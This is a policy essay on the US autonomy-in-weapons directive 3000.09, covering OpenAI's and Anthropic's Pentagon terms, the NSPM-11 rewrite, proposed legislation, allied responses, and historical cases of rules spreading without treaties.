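OpenAI published the main clauses of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The clauses cite Directive 3000.09 by number and date. This is one of the clearest documented links between the directive and any text outside the Pentagon's own rules, though it is unsurprising because the Pentagon is a party to the contract.

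The contract permits "all lawful purposes" but bars OpenAI's model from directing autonomous weapons on its own where the law or the department's policy "requires human control". This limit is weaker than it sounds because the directive does not require a human in the loop. Department policy arguably does not require human control of an autonomous weapon that has passed senior review, so the clause might not stop OpenAI's model from directing such a weapon on its own.

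The next sentence of the contract cites the directive for the rule that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must be rigorously tested before deployment. The published clauses do not mention senior review.

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen its limits. The wording only partly supports this. The sentence on testing refers to the directive "dtd 25 January 2023", which suggests that the parties meant that version. But the sentence on human control refers only to "Department policy", which a court could easily read as the policy in force at the time of use. The extracts contain no clause that expressly ties the contract to the older rules.

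| | Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Technical enforcement | None after delivery | Cloud deployment only, with safety software that OpenAI runs and updates |
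| Company staff | Respond to feedback and requests | Cleared engineers and safety researchers help and monitor |
| If the Pentagon changes its policy | Limits stay the same | Limits stay the same, according to OpenAI, but the wording is ambiguous |

OpenAI regards its technical controls as better protection than a usage policy. It has a point, because Anthropic could not enforce its terms or see whether the Pentagon obeyed them. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only contract does not allow. This limit would rule out a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio. The argument is less convincing for a weapon with a reliable data link, which could receive targets from a model in a data centre. In that case, OpenAI's software and staff would have to provide the protection.

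Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same compromise that Anthropic had rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal message and later apologised for its tone. OpenAI opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. On 2 March it strengthened the wording on surveillance, but the additions it published did not change the clause on weapons.

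### The contract provisions of NSPM-11

In June 2026 President Trump extended the Pentagon's position to the whole national security establishment. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 and contains two provisions that directly affect AI suppliers.

Section 2(c) tells agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system on which American personnel depend, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. On its face, this prohibition applies more to OpenAI's arrangement than to Anthropic's. OpenAI runs the safety software around its model and can update it, whereas Anthropic could not technically stop the Pentagon from using a delivered model. Safety software that the Pentagon has approved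 would be acceptable if "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" applies to blocking, disabling and degrading a system as well as modifying it, but the phrase may apply only to modifying it.

Section 3(b) requires agency heads, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can end a contract for default, which treats the supplier as having failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault and normally obliges the government to pay for work already done. The provision also covers subcontractors, which matters for AI companies because their models often reach the government inside another company's product, as Claude did. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as operational needs or testing, but the agency head must report each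 one to the White House within 30 days.

The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads section 3(b) as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Officials will probably apply it that way, but the text is less definite. It never uses the phrase "any lawful use", and a written restriction is not obviously a "capability" to prevent use. It is also unclear how many refusals amount to a repeated pattern. A supplier that cannot predict how officials will interpret these terms has good reason to avoid restrictions altogether.

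The memorandum also replaced one that President Biden had signed in 2024. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), objected that the framework published with the earlier memorandum had prohibited some uses of AI outright, while the new memorandum has no equivalent. If a supplier's contract relies on the government's current policies to limit how its AI is used, the supplier loses protection whenever the government drops one of those policies.

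### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off money, but neither voters nor soldiers chose Amodei. If every supplier wrote its own rules of war, officers would have to know which model was inside each system and what its maker allowed. If a ship's crew had wanted to use Claude against a mass attack by small armed boats, and nobody was sure whether this counted as lethal autonomous warfare, the Pentagon would, on Michael's account, have had to phone Anthropic for an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued on behalf of the America First Policy Institute that Lin had given too little weight to this kind of operational uncertainty.

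A supplier can reply that refusing to sell for a particular use is not a veto over the military, because the Pentagon could buy from OpenAI, Google or xAI, and Amodei offered to help it switch. The developer also knows its model's weaknesses, and a responsible manufacturer does not sell a product for a job it believes the product cannot do safely. Otherwise, the supplier has to trust internal rules that a Secretary can rewrite and a deputy can waive, and the public never sees the results of the reviews that apply them. This reply would be weaker if every capable supplier imposed the same restriction, because the government would then have no one else to buy from.

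The arguments do not apply equally to Anthropic's two limits. On weapons, the company's main claim is about reliability, on which it has expertise. If it is right, the directive's own tests ought to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, and Anthropic's limit would matter mainly when those tests failed or officials waived them. On surveillance, the company claims that the law is out of date. That is a political judgment that Congress has more right to make for the country, although a company can still decline to take part. In either case, the government's democratic argument can justify buying from someone else, but not forbidding defence contractors to do unrelated business with a company that refused.

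Congress could settle part of the dispute over weapons by turning the directive into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would write the existing review process and the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment into statute. An "any lawful use" clause would then cover only uses that complied with those rules, and the Pentagon could not remove them alone. The House committee's version was less detailed and left more to the department. Liang reported that summer that it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would pass Congress.

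## What happens when the issuing government rewrites its directive

The executive branch can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without a vote unless Congress turns it into law. President Trump began a rewrite on 5 June 2026 by signing NSPM-11, the memorandum that also pressed AI suppliers to drop their restrictions. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, required yearly reviews after that, and cancelled the Biden administration's main policy on AI in national security.

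### The policy that NSPM-11 cancelled

President Biden had signed that policy, the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25), in October 2024. Its stated aim was to harness AI while protecting human rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety. Most of the working rules were in a framework that the White House issued with it. Agencies had to keep an inventory of their high-impact uses of AI, assess the risks of each, test the systems in realistic conditions and train the people who oversaw them.

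The framework also restricted some uses of AI. Agencies could not remove humans from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. They also could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff took responsibility for the estimate. The second restriction mattered because Directive 3000.09 may not cover such software.

The White House complained that NSM-25 had "burdened American AI adoption", according to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026). NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance" and gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy, so the old rules lapsed before new ones existed. The nuclear ban survived in statute and in a promise from the administration, but the rule on casualty estimates apparently had no statute behind it. The framework had lasted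 less than twenty months, which gave other governments little time to copy it.

### The order to update Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's 90-day period ended on 3 September. It contained just over 60 working days, well short of the department's standard timetable for a substantive amendment, so the testing and legal offices had less time to object.

The White House gave few instructions about the update's content. It has to promote the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it has to fit the memorandum's general policy, under which agencies should remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also test AI rigorously and make sure that it is reliable and controllable. Officials could cite this policy to justify either abolishing the senior review or keeping it.

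NSPM-11 could even make the directive stricter in one respect, because it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Horowitz's air-to-air missile, which nobody can recall after launch, meets the 2023 standard of human judgment. If its seeker used AI, the missile would be hard to call controllable under this definition. The public text of NSPM-11 does not use the phrase "human judgment", although a classified annex, also due within 90 days, may cover the human role in more detail.

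The department already checks every directive each year against the law and the administration's policies, so the yearly review is new only in its explicit link to advances in AI. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be out of date within six months. That is a good reason to revise the directive often, but frequent revision makes it harder for other governments to follow. If a ministry took as long to adapt the American text as Britain took with its AI principles, the Pentagon might replace the text before the ministry finished.

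### No public replacement by December

As of 5 December 2026, the January 2023 text was the last known public version of the directive. The Washington Examiner commentary *Trump's AI mandate*, published the week of the deadline, still described the update as a future opportunity.

The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the update without releasing it, or Hegseth may have changed the policy by an unpublished memorandum. Congress should find out about any change before foreign governments do, because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and explain the reasons.

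Meanwhile the department has been reorganising the people who buy and use these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring procurement and operations together so that units in combat could adapt their drones faster (Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its organisers plan to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, start operations by 1 October, and consult Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment. According to their memo of 30 November, if Congress does not legislate, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

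Vincent's articles on the command do not mention a revised directive, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the articles cover organisation rather than weapons policy. Under the 2023 text, the new command would need senior review like any other part of the department.

A government can change an internal order quickly, while a treaty amendment would take years. In November, for example, Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" of recent guidance on how his department approves counter-drone weapons for purchase and fielding (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

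### What the new text might contain

Just Security argued in July for keeping the directive's definitions and making them more precise. The Pentagon has not explained how narrowly an operator must define a "specific target group". This affects who is responsible for an attack as well as how the weapon is classified. If the drone swarm sent after the scattered tanks carried out an unlawful attack, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target should be held responsible.

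Part of the argument for modest change is that legislators, companies and diplomats outside the department already use the directive's vocabulary, often to mean different things. According to a 2021 UN report, the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, may have been used against retreating forces in Libya without a data link to its operator. Some analysts called the drone fully autonomous, but its manufacturer disputed this and says an operator is meant to carry out the strikes. Clearer definitions would at least show which facts mattered, though they would not establish what happened in Libya.

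In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington want to widen the definition of an autonomous weapon to include any agent that can select and engage targets by itself, whether it is built into a munition or commands one. They point out that the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, yet people still apply the term mainly to drones and munitions. In Ukraine, drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, and Ukrainian forces coordinate theirs with battlefield software called Delta. Bondar and Mande expect this type of software to start choosing targets and assigning weapons without an operator.

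Suppose software monitors a battlefield, picks out forty vehicles and sends a drone to each. Each drone attacks only its assigned vehicle. A programme office might therefore classify the drones as guided munitions and the software as a planning tool, and send neither to senior review. The 2023 text arguably covers the combination already, since no operator selected the vehicles, but the CSIS definition would remove the doubt.

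The CSIS proposal is less clear about software that only recommends targets. Under its formal definition, Lavender would probably not be an autonomous weapon, because officers decide whom to attack. But Bondar and Mande also write that the directive should cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill". That would probably include Lavender, and perhaps software that ranks intelligence reports. The Pentagon would have to choose between the formal definition and this broader test.

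Bondar and Mande argue that the United States should experiment sooner because Russia is already learning from the autonomous systems it uses in Ukraine. But unless the Pentagon also added exemptions, their definition would send more projects to the three senior officials, who have not publicly acknowledged any approvals.

Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, was more worried about haste than definitions. A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, he wrote to Hegseth that an update to the directive could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths if it cut testing or weakened reviews (Gallego 2026). American forces depend on other countries for bases and permission to fly over their territory, and a host government might withdraw either after an accident. That would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident. Gallego asked whether the department had assessed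 this risk and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. About a week after the letter, NOTUS reported that none had arrived. Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 revision, was less concerned. He told NOTUS that the drafters had meant it to accommodate new technology, and that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. But he also thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions on force into law. Without legislation, the Pentagon can ignore all of these proposals.

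### Congress and the directive

So far Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report on its policy rather than keep it. The Pentagon must report changes to the policy, and the defence act for fiscal 2025 also requires an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The following year's act, the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of each waiver of the senior review. The duty extends to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon could not avoid it by reissuing the policy under another number. But if the Pentagon narrowed the senior review, a weapon that no longer needed approval would not need a waiver, and Congress would have to rely on the annual report to learn about such a weapon.

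Two proposals would regulate the weapons themselves. The Senate Armed Services Committee included the first in its defence bill for fiscal 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the second, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act; U.S. Senate, 2026), on 8 June.

| | Waiver notice, fiscal 2026 | Senate committee's defence bill, fiscal 2027 | HALO Act |
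|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | No rule | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" | A designated commander exercises "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" |
| Senior review | Report each waiver within 30 days | Puts the existing process into law | Approval before formal development and before fielding, with exceptions |
| Stopping a weapon | No rule | Supervision, ways to intervene, and fail-safes for manual control | Clear procedures to disable every function, and limits on attacks if communications fail |
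| Records | Reason, weapon and expected duration | Target-selection data and logic, and a repository of failures and near misses | Target-selection data, decision logic and operators' actions |
| Last confirmed stage | In force | Reported to the full Senate, 15 June 2026 | Referred to committee, 8 June 2026 |

The committee's text is the more serious of the two proposals because it has support from both parties. It largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the draft. It also favors the weapons, urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to Liang. It would forbid using autonomy or AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

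The House Armed Services Committee's bill would instead instruct the Pentagon to update the directive, taking many of the same issues into account. The rule would remain a directive, so a later Secretary could rewrite it again. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both bills as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, but the Senate version would check it much more firmly.

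There is no confirmation that the Senate provisions had become law by early December, and the Pentagon's memo of 30 November suggests that at least one related part had not. The Senate bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, but the memo still allowed that Congress might not legislate for the command Hegseth had announced.

The HALO Act borrows heavily from the directive. It defines a "specific target group" with the same kind of examples and the same exclusion of general classes, and it requires the same three officials to approve a weapon before formal development. It also reverses some of the changes the Pentagon made in 2023. Its definition of an unintended engagement again covers force "resulting in damage" to unintended targets, wording that Human Rights Watch had criticised the Pentagon for removing. It also restores a safeguard for semi-autonomous uncrewed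 weapons that lose communications, and extends it to autonomous ones.

Under that safeguard, if jamming cut the radio link to the small drone that searches for enemy tanks, the drone would not be allowed to choose and attack a tank that no authorised operator had selected. The wording leaves some room to argue that an operator could meet this requirement by selecting the model of tank in advance. If that isn't enough, the bill would remove one of the main military reasons for buying such a drone.

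Schiff's bill also specifies which version of a policy applies, a point OpenAI's contract leaves ambiguous. It requires weapons to comply with the Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so a later Secretary could not loosen the legal standard by editing the principles.

If Congress passed either proposal, foreign governments could expect the American rule to last longer, because removing it would take another statute. They would still have no right to insist that the United States keep it.

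### Allied responses so far

It is too early to tell how allies will respond to the rewrite, because they have no public text to accept or reject. No ally is confirmed to have kept, revised or dropped a policy because of NSPM-11, and no allied official is confirmed to have given it as a reason. This proves little, since ministries often keep their reasons private and most take longer than six months to change a policy.

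Australia kept to the Political Declaration after the United States had promoted and then neglected it. When Australia issued its implementing policy in March 2026, the State Department's follow-up work had already stopped, and Hegseth's memorandum on "any lawful use" was two months old. But Australian officials may have written most of the policy before Washington lost interest, so they may not have deliberately decided to go on without the Americans.

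The British letter promising faster adoption of AI cited Ukraine's experience, so its appearance in the same month as NSPM-11 is weak evidence that Britain was following Washington. JSP 936 was due for review by November 2026. If the ministry loosens its approval rules, the reasons it gives will be better evidence of American influence than the timing.

The United States has also changed what it asks of its diplomats. In January 2023, the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* cited the revision as proof that the department was a "transparent global leader" in responsible policy, and the Declaration soon followed. NSPM-11 instead orders the State Department to work with allies against threats from foreign AI, including foreign "AI governance and policies" that endanger American security. It does not order anyone to promote the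 revised directive abroad, so even a stricter American rule might spread less than the 2023 text did.

Some of the 2023 text may survive in the UN talks even after the Pentagon replaces it. The explanation of "specific group of targets" that closely matches the 2023 definition entered the record of those talks the day after the Pentagon's deadline. If the Pentagon now changes its definition, American diplomats will have to choose which version to defend when the experts begin drafting in 2027. Britain, Japan and Australia, which often side with the United States in the talks, will then have to decide whether to support them.

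## What earlier cases and research show about spread without treaties

Nobody can yet know whether other governments will keep rules modelled on Directive 3000.09 once the Pentagon replaces its 2023 text. Some older American rules have had longer to spread, including an army order of 1863 on the conduct of war, a NASA standard of 1995 on space debris, and a State Department policy of 2015 on exporting armed drones. Each began inside the US government and spread to other countries without a treaty, at least at first. The army order and the debris standard are well-known successes, but the outcome of the drone policy is less well known.

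### The Lieber Code

Early in the American Civil War, Union commanders made conflicting decisions about whether captured Confederates were traitors or prisoners of war, and about what to do with people who had escaped slavery. Francis Lieber, a German-born professor at Columbia, worked with four generals on instructions that President Lincoln issued on 24 April 1863. The instructions had 157 provisions, on subjects from truces to torture, according to the Library of Congress' *The Lieber Code* (2018).

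Foreign armies could use most of the Lieber Code as it stood. Vöneky (2002), in *Der Lieber's Code und die Wurzeln des modernen Kriegsvölkerrechts*, notes that only the last nine articles deal with civil war. The rest set out what Lieber took to be the existing customs of war between states. In May 1863 Lieber predicted that the German, French and English armies would base similar manuals on the code. Directive 3000.09 is much harder for other countries to reuse, because it assigns its senior review to American posts.

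The Prussian army translated the code and used it as a guideline in its war against France in 1870. The Netherlands published a similar manual in 1871, and France, Switzerland, Serbia, Spain, Britain, Portugal and Italy followed between 1877 and 1896. Vöneky writes that the later manuals copied the code, while the Library of Congress says only that it inspired them. The Library of Congress lists Vöneky's article among its sources, so the two accounts are not independent.

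Seven of these nine armies acted after 1874, when a conference in Brussels produced a draft international code on land warfare. An Italian officer writing a manual in the 1890s could have taken Lieber's rules from the Brussels text without reading Lieber's own code. The two earlier cases, Prussia and the Netherlands, are therefore the best evidence of direct copying.

The link between the code and the international texts is better documented. Russia drafted the preparatory papers for both the Brussels conference and the Hague conference of 1899, and an article from the American Academy in Berlin traces the ideas behind them to the American Civil War regulations. Governments never ratified the Brussels text, but the Hague conference largely confirmed it. In *Working Memoranda*, an American government document, Davis reports that the Russian delegate Martens said at The Hague that Lincoln's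 order had remained the basis of all later efforts. Davis, as an American, had reason to repeat the compliment, but Martens was a foreign official who had taken part in those efforts.

Some claims about the code's influence go too far. Vöneky also traces rules in the Geneva Convention of 1864 to the code, but Henry Dunant and his colleagues in Geneva had begun their campaign for the wounded before Lincoln signed it.

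The Lieber Code, an internal US Army order, took seven years to reach a foreign army, eleven to shape an international draft and thirty-six to shape a treaty. The Hague Convention of 1907, which the code also helped produce, obliged its parties to give their armies instructions that matched its rules.

There is much less evidence that the code changed how soldiers behaved. The Confederate government called it "confused, unassorted, and undiscriminating" but applied some of its rules. Following the code also did not always make an army more humane. Article 17 allowed armies to starve unarmed enemies to speed their surrender, and the Prussians starved Paris during the siege of 1870–71, though they would presumably have done so even if the code had not allowed it. Modern law forbids starving civilians as a method of war.

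The code probably spread because it met a need other armies shared. The Union army had grown from about 30,000 soldiers to a million, with few trained officers, and European states were also building mass armies. Each side in a war also gains if the other treats prisoners decently. The United States kept the code in force until 1914, so foreign armies never had to decide whether to keep rules the United States had dropped. Russia, a great power with its own reasons for wanting a conference, did most of the diplomatic work.

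### Space-debris rules

In 1995 NASA issued a standard telling its engineers to limit the debris their missions left in orbit. It included a "25-year rule": a spacecraft in low orbit should re-enter the atmosphere within 25 years of finishing its mission. The US government adopted similar practices for its other agencies in 2001. A committee of the world's main space agencies, including those of Russia, China, India and Japan, published guidelines with the same limit in 2002, and the UN endorsed its own version in 2007.

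The UN version omitted the 25-year limit and asked only that operators avoid a "long-term presence" in low orbit. The Political Declaration of 2023 omitted senior review in much the same way. But the space agencies' guidelines kept the 25-year limit, so engineers could still design to an exact number. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) describes those guidelines as a baseline for national laws and technical standards.

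Compliance is harder at higher altitudes. Air drag brings down a satellite at about 500 kilometres within a few years, but one at 800 kilometres may stay up for a century or more unless its operator lowers it. ESA therefore reports separately on objects that would not meet the 25-year limit without some action. Its ranges for roughly the past decade are wide because compliance varied greatly from year to year.

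| | Operators that tried to comply | Operators that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites in low orbit that needed action | 20–85% | 5–85% |
| Rocket bodies in low orbit that needed action | 50–95% | 45–90% |
| Satellites in geostationary orbit | 85–100% | 70–90% |

The trend is upward in all three rows. Controlled re-entries, in which the operator chooses where the rocket comes down, also rose from 10 per cent to over 65 per cent in a decade.

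Not all of this improvement is due to the rules. ESA links part of it to large constellations, the fleets of small satellites that provide internet access. They fly so low that almost 90 per cent comply without doing anything. Companies might choose low orbits even without the guidelines, because they give customers faster connections. Among satellites that have finished their missions since 2020, 86 to 99 per cent of those under a tonne were in orbits that comply naturally. Compliance was weaker among heavier satellites, for which the rule is more likely to require a sacrifice, with only 57 per cent on course to leave orbit in time.

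ESA cautions that all these figures are estimates and may change between editions. It also concludes that compliance is still too low to keep space usable in the long run. The common target is 90 per cent, but ESA thinks operators need to get close to 100.

The guidelines also failed to stop the worst single act of pollution in orbit. Engineers had learned habits for retiring satellites, but these did not restrain an armed force that wanted to test a missile. China belonged to the agencies' committee when it destroyed one of its own weather satellites, Fengyun-1C, in a weapons test in January 2007, weeks before UN experts agreed on their text. ESA still lists the fragments as a separate category in its 2025 data on close approaches.

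In most other respects, debris was well suited to a voluntary rule. Every operator's satellites face the same danger, a small group of specialists could agree on the physics, and radar can follow a dead satellite without its owner's permission. Outsiders have no comparable way to check whether a senior official has reviewed a weapon.

The US communications regulator has since cut the deorbiting limit for the satellites it covers from 25 years to five, according to Advanced Television's *ESA*, a trade-press report. The European Space Agency did the same for its own projects in 2023 and hopes others will follow. The space agencies' committee still allows 25 years, so other governments can choose between the old standard and a stricter one. On military AI, by contrast, US allies may soon have to choose between the 2023 directive and a looser one.

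### The 2016 declaration on armed drones

The State Department set export rules for military drones in February 2015 and announced that it would seek international standards. On 5 October 2016 it published a one-page declaration with more than 40 other governments. The declaration states that international law applies to armed drones, that exports should respect existing arms-control norms, and that governments should report exports "where appropriate" (Jensen, *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade*, 2016). A spokesman called it "an important first step toward comprehensive international standards" (AIN, *U.S., Other Nations Sign Declaration on Armed Drone Exports*, 2016).

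Turning an American policy into a multilateral text took only twenty months, far less than for the Lieber Code or the debris rules. One tradeoff was weak wording. An opinion article in Defense News, *New draft on drone export rules more problematic than original* (2016), criticized negotiators for adding words such as "relevant" and "voluntary" and described the draft as less robust than the 2015 American policy.

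By July 2018 the declaration had 53 endorsers, according to *Mapping* (2018) by the campaign group Article 36. China, France, Israel and Turkey were not among them. American officials admitted to Defense News that the United States was the only major producer to sign (*Uncertainty at State Department holding up new agreement on armed drones*, 2017).

The endorsers planned to meet in early 2017 to discuss next steps, but after Donald Trump won the 2016 election, they postponed the meeting to June so that the new administration could decide what it wanted. In March, 113 State Department posts had no nominee, and no senior official was there to give instructions. The other governments were waiting for the United States to lead. A few of them, reportedly including Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, were still drafting more detailed principles with the Americans in 2018. In *Multilateral regulation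 of inhumane weapons and other conventional weapons of humanitarian concern*, a survey of events in 2021, Davis and Maletta found no multilateral discussion of standards beyond this process. They also noted that the United States had meanwhile helped to relax controls on drone exports under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among suppliers.

Sales by countries outside the declaration kept growing. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) records 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65 per cent of them, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent. Since the start of 2021, Turkey has supplied 24 countries with their first large, reusable armed drones, according to Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026). The buyers include Albania and Kosovo, which had both endorsed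 the declaration. Their purchases broke no promise, but its export principles did not apply to Turkey.

American restraint may have helped Turkey become a drone supplier. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed Military Systems* reports that Turkey began developing its own drones after it was unable to import American ones. This is an example of the competition mechanism, in which one country's strict rule creates a market for another.

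The change of administration explains why the meetings lapsed, but not why most major exporters stayed out, since they had already done so under President Obama. According to a 2016 Lawfare article, the declaration was unlikely to have much effect on the spread or use of armed drones. Even with steady American support, it would have covered only a small part of the trade.

The follow-up to the 2023 Declaration on military AI stopped in the same way, but that declaration led to an internal policy in Australia. The drone declaration is not known to have led to a similar policy anywhere.

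| | Lieber Code | Debris rules | Drone declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Armies and lawyers, then Russian diplomacy | Space agencies, then the UN and national regulators | American diplomacy |
| Time taken | 7 years to a foreign army, 36 to a treaty | 7 years to the agencies' guidelines, 12 to the UN's | 20 months to a declaration |
| Critical states | Major European armies took part | Main space powers took part | Most major exporters stayed out |
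| Changed conduct | Little systematic evidence | More disposal, partly because of constellations | No known case |
| Likely reason | It met a shared need and mostly restated custom | Operators shared a danger and had an exact limit | It had few exporters and depended on one organiser |

### How statistical studies look for copying

Three cases chosen for their interest cannot show how often rules spread, or why. Political scientists have tried to answer these questions with larger samples. The main difficulty they face is the common-cause problem, also called Galton's problem after the statistician Francis Galton, who raised it in the 1880s when discussing similar customs in different societies.

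A typical study lists every country in every year until it adopts a policy, and then estimates its chance of adopting that year. In simplified form:

chance of adoption = f(a × domestic conditions + b × earlier foreign adoptions + year effect)

For a rule that senior officials must approve autonomous weapons, the domestic conditions might include whether a country makes such weapons and which treaties it has joined. The year effect accounts for events that affect every country, such as a war that reveals a new technology. Researchers weight foreign adoptions by how closely two countries are connected. If *b*, the coefficient on these weighted adoptions, is still positive after these adjustments, other countries' choices help to predict adoption.

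The choice of weights can also help distinguish the four mechanisms of diffusion. A ministry's response mainly to its military rivals suggests competition, while a response to its allies suggests learning, emulation or pressure. Beth Simmons and Zachary Elkins used this approach in *The Globalization of Liberalization* (2004), a study of when governments opened or restricted their economies. Domestic conditions alone could not explain the pattern, because governments also responded to the policies of their economic competitors and of culturally similar countries, which Simmons and Elkins interpreted as a search for suitable models.

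Craig Volden's *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006) tested whether American states learn from one another by comparing pairs of states running a children's health insurance programme. States were more likely to imitate those that had succeeded in insuring poor children. This suggests learning, since a state only following fashion would have had less reason to favour the successful ones.

But with these methods, independent choices can look like copying. In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (2008), Volden, Michael Ting and Daniel Carpenter compared imaginary governments that could learn from each other's experiments with ones that could learn only from their own. Both sets produced many of the same patterns, which means that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have arisen without diffusion. Weighting by alliances has a similar weakness, because allies often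 face the same enemy and buy the same equipment. A positive *b* could then reflect a shared problem that the domestic measures did not capture.

The data on military AI are probably too thin for a regression. Very few ministries have published a rule specifying which senior official must approve an autonomous weapon, and two or three adoptions would reveal little. Ministries also have many possible sources to copy. Tallberg and colleagues cite an inventory that counted 154 AI governance initiatives by national authorities and 166 by international organisations between 2015 and 2021. In 2023 they described most research on global AI governance as descriptive or policy-oriented.

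Zoe Stanley-Lockman's *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (2021), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is a good example of descriptive research. She sorted American allies by whether their views on the ethics of military AI were articulated, emerging or nascent, and compared where they agreed and differed. This kind of comparison can reveal shared wording and gaps that diplomats might close. The study was not designed to measure how much the Pentagon's principles caused the agreement, and it appeared before NATO and Britain published their own principles. A researcher would need drafting records or interviews with the officials who wrote the allied texts to establish influence.

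### Whether practice comes before rules

All of this research starts from written policies. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022) that this is the wrong place to start, because norms can also develop from what armed forces repeatedly do.

Bode and Huelss draw mainly on the history of air defence. Over several decades, engineers automated the detection, tracking and ranking of incoming aircraft and missiles, and in some modes the firing. Operators now had only to approve or veto what the system proposed, often within seconds and without knowing how it had reached its assessment. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. Armed forces nevertheless kept buying and using such systems, with little public debate about the operator's role. According to Bode and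 Huelss, this minimal human control had come to seem normal before diplomats began discussing what human control should mean.

The American directive fits this account quite well. When the Pentagon first issued it in 2012, the US Navy had been using the Phalanx gun for 32 years, and the directive exempted supervised defences of that kind from senior review. In Geneva, Singapore rejected Ireland's proposal on human judgment because air defences could not comply with it. In both cases, existing weapons limited the rules officials were willing to write.

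But governments may have accepted a small human role in air defence simply because missiles are fast. If a ministry bought its first such system today, the operators would have the same few seconds to react, even if nobody had used one before. The argument that earlier use lowered the standard is stronger if the lower standard has spread to weapons whose operators have more time. The Pentagon has partly resisted that spread by limiting its exemption for defending crewed ships and bases to fast or massed attacks.

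### Ukraine, Russia and Israel

The war in Ukraine creates strong pressure to reduce the human role in drone strikes. An ordinary drone needs a radio link, and jamming that link can make the drone useless. CSIS estimates that a strike by one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. An army that uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month has good reason to automate some of those jobs.

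So far, Ukrainian practice does not seem to have gone far beyond the American rules. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and navigation aids as routine, and Directive 3000.09 allows both in a semi-autonomous weapon if an operator chooses the target, as the commander still does in the typical strike.

The evidence on Russia is inconsistent. The same CSIS paper states that nobody has fielded a drone with complete autonomy, though Russia has come closest with its V2U. It later states that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", perhaps using a looser definition. Either way, Russia has not openly claimed a right to do without human control, and in the UN talks it accepted that such control is important.

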